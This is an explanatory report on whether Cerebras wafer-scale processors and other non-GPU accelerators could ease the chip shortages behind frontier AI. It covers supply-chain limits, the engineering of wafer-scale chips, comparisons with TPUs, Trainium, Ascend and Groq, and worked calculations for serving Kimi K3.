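# Could wafer-scale processors and other alternative AI chips shift frontier AI away from GPU bottlenecks?

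## What limits the computing power behind frontier AI, and what the claim says

Frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones at any given time, run on AI accelerators, which are chips built to do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and most of the GPUs come from the American company Nvidia. Google, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei design other kinds of accelerators. Cerebras, a Californian firm, makes a single processor out of a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other companies cut into dozens of separate chips. Nvidia held over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware. Leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can buy.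 Whether chips other than GPUs could ease that shortage depends on what causes it.

### What training and running a model require of a chip

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes with parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, because it also runs the computation backwards to work out how each parameter should change.

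*AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a specification list from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives Nvidia's B200 GPU 180 GB of memory, a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second and a speed of 9,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers (the dense rate, with no numbers skipped). Halving the precision of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, so at 16 bits the B200 manages about a quarter as much, 2,250 trillion. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the training of Meta's Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. One B200 running at its full 16-bit speed would need almost 90 years to do this. Developers therefore spread training over thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results and sit idle when the links between them are too slow.

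Running a trained model, or inference, has two stages with different bottlenecks. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. With a 4,000-token prompt, it can use each weight it fetches from memory 4,000 times, so arithmetic limits its speed. For Llama 3 70B, this stage would take a B200 at least about a quarter of a second. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch all the weights again for every token. At 16 bits each, the weights fill 140 GB. Reading them takes 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.06 milliseconds. With only one user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time, and that user would get at most 57 tokens a second.

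Engineers describe this with the roofline model. It uses a task's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations done for each byte moved. Multiplying that by a chip's memory bandwidth gives the speed that memory allows, and the chip can run no faster than that or its peak arithmetic rate, whichever is lower. The B200 needs about 280 operations per byte to reach its peak 16-bit rate, but decode for one user involves only about one.

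The usual remedy is batching, that is, serving many requests together so that each weight, once fetched, does work for all of them. Some 280 simultaneous requests would bring the two sides into balance, if memory allowed it. But every open request has its own KV cache, the stored intermediate results that spare the model from rereading the whole text for each new token. The cache's size in bytes is

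2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number,

which for Llama 3 70B comes to 1.3 GB at 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000. After loading the weights, the B200 has 40 GB to spare. That is room for 30 short conversations, or for not quite one very long one. With 30 on board, the chip reads 179 GB at each step, so each user's speed falls from 57 to about 45 tokens a second, while total output rises from 57 to about 1,340. Commercial services split models over several chips and store weights in 8 or 4 bits, which moves all these figures without removing the trade-off. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, treat it as the fundamental choice in inference: many tokens per chip, or many tokens per second for each user.

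Mixture-of-experts models need even more memory relative to arithmetic. They contain parallel sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B, for instance, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for any one token, which cuts the arithmetic by almost three quarters. All 93.4 GB of parameters must still stay loaded, because the next token may need any of the experts.

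A chip can therefore do well on one measure and poorly on another. GPUs keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Cerebras's processor keeps them in SRAM, very fast memory on the same silicon as the processor. This SRAM has thousands of times the bandwidth of HBM, but it holds 44 GB, about a quarter of the B200's capacity.

### Where supply can run short

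Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the AI policy institute IAPS. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD (Nvidia's main rival in GPUs) all send their designs to the same manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC prints the processors on wafers, in generations named by nanometres (5, 3 and, most recently, 2). Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the HBM. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and HBM in one unit; TSMC's main version is called CoWoS. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these stages.

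The main bottleneck in AI chip production changes from year to year. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. The exact shares are uncertain because Epoch AI infers chip volumes from company revenues, but the gap is far too wide to be an artefact of that method. Packaging and memory, rather than wafers, were the main limits on AI chip production that year. By 2026 wafers were also in short supply. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, which relays the view of the market researcher TrendForce, attributes this to AI chips moving to the 3-nanometre generation before phone and PC processors had left it for the next one. Packaging also remained scarce. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief executive,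 C.C. Wei, told analysts in July that packaging was so tight that it limited customers' growth.

Finished chips also need buildings, cooling and about 1,000 watts of power each. If electricity were the scarcest input, extra chips of any make would sit unused, and only a chip that did more work per watt would help. But cloud companies told TSMC in January that they had arranged their power supply five or six years earlier, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" (TSMC, 2026). This account is second-hand, and the customers who gave it have strong reason to press for more wafers. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that by October TSMC had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply at American data centres, and that the company reported good results.

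Software is also a bottleneck. A model runs well on a chip only after engineers have written efficient low-level programs, called kernels, for the model's main operations, and for most of the past two decades they have written them for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Even if a new accelerator arrives on time with impressive specifications, it may deliver only a fraction of its specified performance until its software matures.

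### Three meanings of "GPU bottleneck"

The phrase "GPU bottleneck" can refer to any of three dependencies. The first is commercial dependence on Nvidia, a single firm that sets the price and decides which customers get chips first. The second is technical dependence on the GPU design. A processor that fetches its weights from HBM has to batch many users together to be economical, which limits the speed each user gets. The third is industrial dependence on shared factories, which constrains Nvidia's competitors as much as Nvidia. A new chip can reduce one of these dependencies without changing the others.

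| Chip | Relieves dependence on Nvidia? | On the GPU design? | On the shared factories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's GPUs | Yes | No | No |
| Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium | Yes | Partly: different arithmetic units, but still HBM | No |
| Cerebras's WSE-3 | Yes | Yes | Partly: TSMC wafers, but no HBM or CoWoS |
| Huawei's Ascend | Yes | Partly: different arithmetic units, but still HBM | Yes, through a separate chain that export controls constrain |

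The TPU and Trainium show how much the first and last columns can differ. Wei told analysts in July that AI processors of every type use the same leading-edge technologies at TSMC, which works with its customers to divide the wafers among them. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that Amazon's chip unit secured more 3-nanometre capacity in September, when 3-nanometre wafers, 2-nanometre wafers and CoWoS were all in short supply. Amazon therefore needs fewer Nvidia chips, but the world may not have more chips overall, because another customer may have gone without that capacity.

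Cerebras comes closer to an independent source of supply, though not as close as its lack of HBM suggests. It packages its processors in-house and uses 5-nanometre wafers, a generation behind the one in tightest supply. But TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, so demand for the newer chips can still reduce the supply of older wafers. Each Cerebras system also comes with a server holding 6 terabytes of ordinary memory, and the main makers of that memory are the same companies that make HBM. When memory prices climbed, Xie and colleagues raised their estimate of the hardware cost from $350,000 to $450,000 per rack.

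Conversely, a developer can escape the speed limit of the GPU design but become more dependent on Nvidia by buying Nvidia chips that use technology from Groq, a start-up whose own chips also rely on SRAM. Nvidia licensed that technology in December 2025 and hired many of Groq's people.

Leaving TSMC altogether is slow. Wei told analysts in January that a chip designer needs two to three years to master a new manufacturing process and another one to two to raise production. Even a rival factory with spare capacity therefore could not relieve a shortage in the year the shortage began.

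### The capacity, speed and access claims

"Other chips could shift frontier AI" can mean three things, and any of them could hold while the others fail.

The capacity claim is that other chips would add to the world's total computing power. Growth in that total would confirm the claim if it came from inputs GPU makers could not have used, such as a factory outside the shared supply chain, or from a design without HBM in a year when HBM was the scarcest part. Strong sales of TPUs or wafer-scale processors cannot confirm it, since each of those chips may have displaced a GPU. The claim is wrong if the alternatives' share rises but the total only keeps pace with the supply of wafers, packaging and memory. In its favour, a design that avoids the scarcest component can put otherwise idle capacity to use. The argument against it is that the shortage is in supplies every chip designer depends on,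 and that a wafer half covered in SRAM has less room for arithmetic circuits.

The unit of measurement affects this test, because a chip could add little capacity by one measure and a good deal by another. Analysts usually count capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would match it. They usually base that count on arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s), but decode depends mostly on memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of the group's findings, reports that capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

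The speed claim is that other chips would make models faster and thereby more capable. This requires two things. First, somebody has to serve a frontier model at several times the speed that GPUs reach, at a price customers will pay. Second, the extra speed has to lead to more tasks solved within a fixed time, or to faster research. The claim fails if only small models run fast, if GPUs catch up, or if users of faster models finish no more work because they are waiting for tests, experiments or other people. Supporters can point out that a model that reasons at length or works through hundreds of steps gets more done per hour when each step is shorter, and that customers already pay a steep premium for fast tokens, as Xie and colleagues stress. Sceptics can answer that the fastest chips have too little memory and links too weak to serve the largest models cheaply, and that anyone willing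 to wait gets the same answer from a slower chip.

The access claim is that other chips would let different actors train or serve models at the frontier. The clearest confirmation would be a frontier model from a developer that could not have obtained enough Nvidia GPUs because it lacked the money, couldn't get a place in the queue or was blocked by export controls. A frontier model that Google trains on its own TPUs is weaker evidence, because Google could have bought GPUs. The claim would be refuted if the new chips went almost entirely to companies already at the frontier. Two points support the claim: more sellers give buyers more bargaining power, and Huawei's chips reach Chinese developers that American law cuts off from Nvidia's best products. However, Google and Amazon control the two largest families of alternative accelerators and use many of the chips themselves, and nearly all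 of Cerebras's order backlog is for OpenAI.

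## How wafer-scale processors and other AI chips differ from GPUs

On a GPU, moving data from HBM to the arithmetic units slows decode. Cerebras shortens the distance to a fraction of a millimetre by giving each core on the wafer its own small memory.

### Turning a wafer into one processor

A lithography machine prints circuits on a wafer by projecting a pattern of light onto one small area, called the exposure field, and repeating this until the wafer is full. A field can measure at most 858 square millimetres, which limits the size of an ordinary chip. Blank strips called scribe lines separate the fields, and a saw later cuts the wafer apart along them.

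Cerebras leaves the wafer whole. Its current processor, the WSE-3, is a 12 by 7 grid of 84 identical fields, with wires crossing the scribe lines between them to connect the circuits of neighbouring fields, as Xie and colleagues describe. The finished square is 21.5 centimetres on a side and has more than 25 times the silicon area of Nvidia's B200, which joins two dies of nearly the maximum size.

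The wafer carries about 970,000 cores, each covering about a twentieth of a square millimetre. According to Belli and De Sensi's *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026), each core contains an arithmetic engine, 48 KB of SRAM and a router with links to the four neighbouring cores. In each clock cycle, a core can read 16 bytes from its SRAM and write 8. With 900,000 cores working at about 1.4 billion cycles a second, reads from local SRAM alone add up to roughly 20 petabytes a second (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), close to the 21 that Cerebras advertises. Data from elsewhere on the wafer must pass from core to core, one hop per cycle, and takes about 0.7 microseconds to cross the wafer. Programmers therefore have to place the work so that most data travels only a short distance.

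The classic objection to building a processor this large is that manufacturing defects would ruin it. Suppose, for illustration, that a factory leaves one fatal flaw in every 10 square centimetres. A little under half of the largest ordinary dies would have no flaws, but a 462-square-centimetre wafer would have about 46, and the chance of it having none would be around 1 in 10²⁰. Cerebras works around flaws by making the cores tiny and including many spares. A flaw typically disables one of the 970,000 cores, and the company needs only 900,000. Cerebras also orders custom masks (the stencils for the circuit pattern) for the upper wiring layers of each batch of wafers. These layers route connections around the bad cores and restore a regular grid. Xie and colleagues report that nearly 100% of the wafers are usable, although the extra masks add noticeably to the cost.

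Supplying power is just as difficult. The wafer draws about 25 kilowatts at roughly 1 volt, so it needs a current of about 25,000 amperes. If that current came in from the edges, much of the voltage would be lost before it reached the middle. Cerebras puts 84 power converters behind the wafer, one for each field, and feeds the current directly into it. A water-cooled copper plate presses against the other face. Silicon, copper and circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm, which would crack a rigid package, so the plate can slide against the wafer and a flexible connector joins the wafer to the board. The cooling water enters at about 21 °C, whereas Nvidia's rack of 72 GPUs accepts water at up to 45 °C. A data centre for Cerebras machines therefore depends more on chillers.

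### What the specifications mean

The CS-3 is a machine built around one WSE-3. Its successor, the CS-4, contains three WSE-3 Turbos, a faster version of the chip. The table compares both processors with the B200. One PFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations a second.

| | Nvidia B200 | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory for weights | 180 GB HBM | 44 GB SRAM | 44 GB SRAM |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s | 43,200 TB/s |
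| 16-bit arithmetic, dense | 2.25 PFLOP/s | about 15.6 PFLOP/s | 25 to 31 PFLOP/s |
| 16-bit arithmetic, advertised sparse rate | 4.5 PFLOP/s | 125 PFLOP/s | 250 PFLOP/s |
| Bandwidth to other chips, each way | 900 GB/s | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| Power | about 1 kW | about 25 kW | about 42 to 45 kW, with its share of the rack |

The two arithmetic rows need explaining. When Cerebras launched the WSE-3 in March 2024, it advertised "125 petaflops of peak AI performance". This is a sparse rate, which includes multiplications by zero that the core skips to save time, since they add nothing to a sum. Cerebras assumed that only one number in eight is not zero, so the dense rate is 125 divided by eight, or 15.6 PFLOP/s. Nvidia also advertises sparse rates, but assumes that only half the numbers are zero.

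Sources differ slightly on the ratio of sparse to dense performance. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* gives the Turbo 250 PFLOP/s sparse and 25 dense, a ten-to-one ratio that would put the original WSE-3 at 12.5 dense. The previous processor, the WSE-2, had the same ratio. TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* lists it at 7.5 PFLOP/s dense, a tenth of its sparse rating. Xie and colleagues state the eight-to-one assumption for the WSE-3 itself, so 15.6 PFLOP/s is better supported. Under either ratio, the advertised number is eight to ten times too high for an ordinary language model.

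A model could in principle run at the higher rate if it were trained to have mostly zero weights, but the models in wide commercial use are not built this way. Mixture-of-experts models skip most of their weights, but they skip whole experts at a time, which also saves arithmetic on a GPU. Zeros would not necessarily ease the wafer's memory shortage either. According to *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (2026), Cerebras's interface to PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks, still stores a sparse model at full size and adds a mask that marks the zeros.

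On dense arithmetic, the wafer matches about seven B200s but uses as much silicon as more than 25 of them and as much power as 25, so the GPU does three to four times as much arithmetic per watt and per square millimetre. TechInsights attributed Cerebras's long delay in disclosing the WSE-2's arithmetic rate to the same weakness. The gap widens at lower precision. Xie and colleagues give the WSE-3 the same 15.6 PFLOP/s for 8-bit as for 16-bit numbers, while Nvidia's GPUs speed up each time the numbers get shorter. At 4 bits, which many services now use, one Nvidia B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOP/s, and one of the newer Rubin GPUs reaches 35, which is more than twice the wafer's rate.

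The wafer can keep more of its arithmetic units busy than a GPU can when memory bandwidth is the limit. To run at its full dense rate, it needs only 0.74 operations per byte read from memory, while the B200 needs about 280. Single-user decode supplies about one, so in theory the wafer can run at full speed on a task that leaves a GPU almost idle. There is some evidence from outside AI that programs can reach this bandwidth in practice. Belli and De Sensi wrote a program for stencil computations, which update every point of a grid from its neighbours and are normally slowed by waiting for memory. It ran up to 342 times as fast on a WSE-3 as comparable code on Nvidia's A100, and it used nearly all of the arithmetic or memory speed available. The A100 dates from 2020, so the ratio overstates the wafer's advantage over newer GPUs, but the program's high utilization of the wafer does not depend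 on which GPU is used for comparison.

### Why memory and outside connections are hard to add

An SRAM cell takes six transistors to store one bit, so 44 GB needs about 2.1 trillion transistors, more than half of the 4 trillion on the wafer. For decades, each new manufacturing generation made these cells smaller, which let Cerebras add memory without giving up cores. The figures in *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) show that this stopped with the WSE-3. Capacity rose from 18 GB on the WSE-1 of 2019 to 40 GB on the WSE-2, but only to 44 GB on the WSE-3, although the WSE-3 has over 50% more transistors than the WSE-2.

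Newer manufacturing processes would add little SRAM to a wafer. TSMC's most common 3-nanometre process has SRAM cells the same size as those in the WSE-3's 5-nanometre process, and Xie and colleagues expect no real shrinkage at 2 nanometres either. GPU designers can add memory by putting taller or additional HBM stacks next to the processor; the B300 already has 288 GB. But Cerebras engineers told the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that logic and memory already fill the whole wafer, as Gear Live's *Cerebras Built a Chip the Size of a Dinner Plate* (2026) reports, so every additional gigabyte of SRAM would take space from cores.

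The other limit comes from how the wafer is printed. Wires can cross the scribe lines only if each field's right edge matches the next one's left edge, so all 84 fields carry the same pattern. Transmitters for signals leaving the wafer are useful only near its rim, and 50 of the 84 fields do not touch the rim. A transmitter added to the pattern therefore also appears in those 50 fields, where no cable can reach it. Each transmitter takes up 1 to 3 square millimetres, enough space for dozens of cores, and leaves a hole in the grid that messages must go around. Printing a different pattern at the rim would avoid the waste, but Xie and colleagues consider this unworkable because the factory would have to swap masks on a half-finished wafer and still line up every connection.

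The WSE-3 therefore has 150 GB/s of off-wafer bandwidth, a sixth of what a single B200 has for its links to other GPUs. Nvidia fits about 130 times as much bandwidth into each millimetre of chip edge. The cores can read the wafer's entire 44 GB of memory in about 2 microseconds, but refilling it from outside takes at least 0.3 seconds, about 140,000 times as long. Cerebras sells external memory units that hold a terabyte or more, but their data reaches the wafer through the same slow connection, so the weights must already be on the wafer for fast decode. A model too large for one wafer has to be divided among several in a way that sends very little data between them.

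### The CS-4 and the plans for its successors

The CS-4, which Cerebras announced in August 2026, does not change either limit. Its chip, the WSE-3 Turbo, has the same design, 5-nanometre process and 44 GB of memory as the WSE-3. Cerebras raised the clock from about 1.4 to 2.8 GHz, which doubled arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and off-wafer bandwidth. To power the faster chip, the company moved the final power converters to within half a millimetre of the wafer, compared with about 50 millimetres in a typical GPU system.

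Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, estimate that a rack of three wafers draws 125 to 135 kilowatts, nearly twice as much per wafer as the previous generation. They conclude that performance per watt improved slightly at best. On its product page, *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, Cerebras claims up to ten times the CS-3's throughput per watt. The hardware figures cannot account for a gain that large, so most of it would have to come from using the machine differently, for example through disaggregated inference, in which other chips handle prefill and the wafers handle decode.

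The CS-4 makes this division of labour easier. A replaceable module at the edge of each wafer translates Cerebras's own signals into standard Ethernet, so operators can connect the machine to other companies' accelerators and later upgrade the network without replacing the wafer. Direct links between wafers also cut message delay from 5 microseconds to 2. That is still several times longer than a signal takes to cross one wafer, and Xie and colleagues judge it too slow for splitting a layer's experts across several wafers.

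The CS-5, planned for 2027, is supposed to use a new wafer. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) sets targets of up to 5,000 tokens a second per user on the largest models and support for models of more than 50 trillion parameters. It gives no memory capacity, manufacturing process or arithmetic rate for the new wafer, so outsiders cannot yet check whether the design could meet those targets. It is also unclear whether the wafer's external connections will change. In a joint announcement on December 1, 2026, Cerebras and Nvidia said they were exploring NVLink Fusion, a way to attach other firms' processors to Nvidia's fast GPU links. A better external link would help only if the wafer's edge could supply enough data to fill it.

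Cerebras plans to greatly increase memory in the CS-6, which has no announced date, by stacking DRAM directly on the wafer. DRAM is denser than SRAM and is also used in HBM. The company expects this to reduce the equipment needed for a large model by a factor of ten. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) infers that the stacked DRAM would also let Cerebras shrink the SRAM and use the space for more arithmetic. If so, some data would move to slower memory, and the effect on speed would depend on the connections between the layers. Those connections are a serious engineering risk. Factories already bond wafers together, but they normally cut the bonded wafers into small chips afterwards. In the CS-6, two complete wafers would have to stay joined across their full width while one of them gives off tens of kilowatts of heat.

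In a similar proposal for the outside connections, Cerebras and the optical-components company Ranovus are working on a wafer of optical transmitters that would be bonded on top of the processor, so that data could leave from the whole surface instead of only the rim. Optical parts tolerate only a narrow range of temperatures, and the design would require aligning a great many glass fibres precisely with the wafer. Cerebras says that language models do not need the extra bandwidth and that the project is for scientific computing. Xie and colleagues, however, consider the scarce bandwidth a real handicap in serving large models.

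### TPUs, Trainium, Ascend, Groq and single-model chips

Most other alternatives to the GPU keep its memory system but change how the chip does arithmetic. A useful comparison is how long each chip takes to read its whole memory once. If the memory were full of weights, this would be the shortest possible time per token.

| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Time to read it all once |
|---|---|---|---|
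| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB HBM | 8 TB/s | 23 milliseconds |
| Google TPU, 7th generation (Ironwood) | 192 GB HBM | 7.4 TB/s | 26 milliseconds |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB HBM | 4.9 TB/s | 29 milliseconds |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB HBM | 3.2 TB/s | 40 milliseconds |
| Groq LP30 | 0.5 GB SRAM | 150 TB/s | 0.003 milliseconds |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB SRAM | 21,000 TB/s | 0.002 milliseconds |

The figures come from the manufacturers, except those for the Ascend, which are analysts' estimates. The four HBM chips differ by less than a factor of two, while the SRAM chips are about ten thousand times faster. In exchange, the Groq chip can hold less than a hundredth of a small commercial model such as Llama 3 70B.

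Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do most of their arithmetic in large matrix units. Each unit is a grid of simple cells that multiply, add and pass their numbers to the next cell, so each number fetched from memory is used in a hundred or more operations. Nvidia's GPUs also contain matrix units, but these are smaller and sit inside a processor that must run many other kinds of program. A TPU devotes less silicon to that flexibility, but it loses more performance when a model includes operations that do not fit the grid. Google wires each Ironwood TPU directly to its neighbours in a three-dimensional lattice of up to 9,216 chips, whereas Nvidia connects 72 GPUs through central switches. The lattice suits large training runs, in which chips exchange data in regular patterns.

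Huawei's Ascend chips also combine matrix units with HBM. Export controls bar Huawei from TSMC's newest manufacturing processes, so each Ascend 910C performs 16-bit arithmetic at roughly a third of the B200's speed and has 40% of its memory bandwidth. To compensate, Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 of the chips with optical cables. The system is powerful but uses far more electricity than Nvidia's hardware for the same work.

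Like Cerebras, Groq relies on SRAM, but it cuts its wafers into ordinary chips. Matching the memory of one WSE-3 takes 88 of its LP30 chips, which Nvidia is now bringing to market. Each LP30 has about 1.2 TB/s of outside bandwidth, eight times that of the whole wafer, because a small chip has a lot of edge for its area and designers can put transmitters along it. Groq therefore avoids Cerebras's problem of moving data off the wafer, but it has to coordinate hundreds of small chips. Its compiler plans every movement of data in advance, down to the clock cycle, so the chips do not have to wait for one another unpredictably. Stacking extra SRAM on top is also easier with small chips, because the surface to bond is far smaller than a wafer, and Xie and colleagues report that a later version, the LP40, will do this.

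Some start-ups give up almost all flexibility. Etched designs a chip that runs only transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. Taalas, a Canadian company, went further in early 2026 with a chip that has the weights of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits. The chip doesn't have to fetch weights, so it needs neither HBM nor SRAM to store them. But it can never run a different model, and 8 billion parameters take up most of a full-sized die. At that density, a model with a trillion parameters would need more than a hundred different chips, and the developer would have to order a new set for every new version. Patel and Singh find that specialised chips do best on stable, high-volume workloads. Frontier models are used at high volume, but their developers replace them every few months.

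## What calculation predicts for running large models

Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, makes it possible to check these designs by calculation. Its weights and configuration are public, Cerebras has explained how to lay it out on wafers, and several teams have run it on GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active per token.

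### The speed ceiling for a single user

Nearly all of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns takes 2MNK operations. If the chip reads both matrices from memory and writes the result back, Xie and colleagues give the arithmetic intensity as

2MNK ÷ ((MK + KN + MN) × b),

where b is the number of bytes per number. In a language model, the K-by-N matrix holds the weights, and M is the number of tokens the chip processes together. Take a weight matrix of 7,168 by 7,168 (7,168 is the width of K3's layers) in 16-bit numbers. During prefill of a 4,000-token prompt, the formula gives about 1,890 operations per byte. During decode for one user, M is 1 and the formula gives 1. The weights then make up almost all the traffic, and the formula shrinks to roughly 2M ÷ b.

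Written as a formula, the roofline rule is

speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

K3 performs about 208 billion operations per token, two for each active parameter. About 49 billion of the active parameters belong to experts and take 4 bits each. The other 55 billion take 16 bits each, so the hardware has to read about 135 GB for every token and performs 1.5 operations per byte read.

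With 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, an Nvidia B200 GPU can then perform at most about 12 trillion operations a second, half a percent of its 16-bit peak. The model doesn't fit on one GPU, but if it did, each token would take 17 milliseconds. Eight GPUs, each reading an eighth of the weights at the same time, would take 2.1 milliseconds per token, which limits them to about 470 tokens a second.

On the CS-4's WSE-3 Turbo, memory could supply data fast enough for more than twice the chip's peak arithmetic rate, so arithmetic sets the limit. The operations for one token would take 7 or 8 microseconds, which would allow over 100,000 tokens a second. No wafer system comes close to that speed. The roofline calculation omits the time signals spend travelling, and on the wafer this matters more than memory or arithmetic.

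Delays also limit GPU speed. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, by LMSYS, the group behind the open-source serving software SGLang, reports 112.5 tokens a second for one user on Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, or 8.9 milliseconds per token. If eight GPUs shared the work, as in LMSYS's other decode tests, reading the weights would account for only about a quarter of that time. The rest comes to about 37 microseconds for each of the model's 185 attention and expert blocks. LMSYS traces it to starting hundreds of small programs per token and to GPUs waiting for one another. Adding GPUs does not necessarily help. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*, a service operator's account, gives 79.5 tokens a second for one user on 16 B200s, although its software set-up was different, so the comparison is only rough. When developers split a model this finely, coordination can take longer than reading the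 weights from memory, which is the usual explanation for slow decode.

### Fitting Kimi K3 on 59 wafers

Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, rounds K3 up to 3 trillion parameters at 4 bits each. The weights therefore take 1.5 TB, or about 16 GB for each of K3's 93 layers.

Twenty-four of the layers use full attention, in which each new token attends to every earlier one, so they need a KV cache that grows with the text. (Chieng calls these layers "dense", but the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, uses that word in a different sense and lists only one dense layer.) The other 69 use linear attention, which condenses the earlier text into a state of fixed size. Two linear layers share a wafer and take up 32 of its 44 GB. Each full-attention layer gets its own wafer, which leaves 28 GB for the KV cache. The linear layers therefore need 35 wafers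 and the full-attention layers need 24, for a total of 59.

Chieng's simplifications have little effect on the result. About 2.7 trillion of the 2.8 trillion parameters belong to experts and do take 4 bits each, plus a small scale factor for every 32 parameters. With the remainder at 16 bits, the total is nearly 1.6 TB, or about 17 GB a layer, so two layers still fit on a wafer. The linear layers' states are also small enough to ignore. Based on the figures in SGLang's *Kimi K3*, each request's state takes about 13 MB on a wafer with two linear layers, so the spare space would hold the states of several hundred requests.

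The method's estimate also roughly matches a system Cerebras has built. VentureBeat reports that Cerebras runs Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, on about 20 CS-3 systems. If K2.6 has 61 layers like its predecessor K2.5, each layer takes about 8 GB at 4 bits. Putting three layers on each wafer would leave 19 GB for the cache and require 21 wafers.

A request passes through the 59 wafers in order. The weights stay in place, and only the activations, the small intermediate results, move from one wafer to the next. Xie and colleagues point out that the wafer's links are too slow for the usual GPU method, which splits each layer among several chips and combines the results many times per token.

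To keep the whole line busy, the system needs at least 59 requests in progress, one per wafer, and more if it divides the work into finer stages, as Chieng says Cerebras does in production. Every request needs its own cache on all 24 full-attention wafers. K3 stores 576 numbers per token in each full-attention layer. At 8 bits each, the cache for a request of 256,000 tokens (Chieng's assumed average) takes 147 MB per wafer, so 28 GB has room for about 190 such requests. With those requests spread over 59 wafers, each wafer processes about three at a time.

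The 58 hops to the last wafer and one more back to the first take roughly 2 microseconds each, or 118 microseconds per token. Together with the arithmetic, they lower the ceiling from over 100,000 tokens a second to about 8,000. Chieng gives a speed of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second or more for models of this size. At 1,000 to 2,000, each token takes 500 to 1,000 microseconds, and the hops take 12 to 24% of that time. Most of the rest presumably goes to moving data across each wafer and to cores waiting for others to finish. Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to reach nearly 4,000 tokens a second on frontier models. At that speed, the hops would take almost half the time per token for K3 on 59 wafers.

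This delay grows with the model. StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* reports Cerebras's claim of more than 1,000 tokens a second on models with over 10 trillion parameters. Scaling up from K3, a model that size would need about 200 wafers and spend 0.4 milliseconds per token on hops. That fits within the 1 millisecond per token available at 1,000 tokens a second, but it would rule out 4,000 tokens a second, which allows only 0.25 milliseconds per token.

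Arithmetic also becomes a limit again when requests are long. Each of K3's 96 attention heads compares the new token with every token in the cache. At 256,000 tokens, this takes about 1.3 trillion operations per output token, six times as many as the weights require. If all 190 requests ran at 2,000 tokens a second, every full-attention wafer would have to sustain 70 to 85% of its peak arithmetic rate, which few real programs achieve. The system therefore probably can't serve the maximum number of long requests at its top speed. A speed of 1,000 tokens a second for each request is more plausible.

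At 42 to 45 kilowatts per wafer, 59 CS-4 wafers need 2.5 to 2.7 megawatts. The same number of slower CS-3 wafers would need about 1.4 megawatts. Xie and colleagues estimate that 40 systems cost more than $20 million. At that rate, 59 would cost roughly $30 million, or over $150,000 for each long request the machine can handle at once.

### The same money spent on GPUs

Xie and colleagues estimate that 24 CS-3 systems cost about as much as five GB300 racks, each with 72 GPUs and 20 TB of HBM, so one wafer costs about as much as 15 GPUs. They expect a CS-4 wafer to cost about as much to build as a CS-3 wafer. At that ratio, 59 wafers would cost about as much as 885 GPUs, or about 12 racks. Those GPUs would have around 250 TB of memory, compared with 2.6 TB on the wafers.

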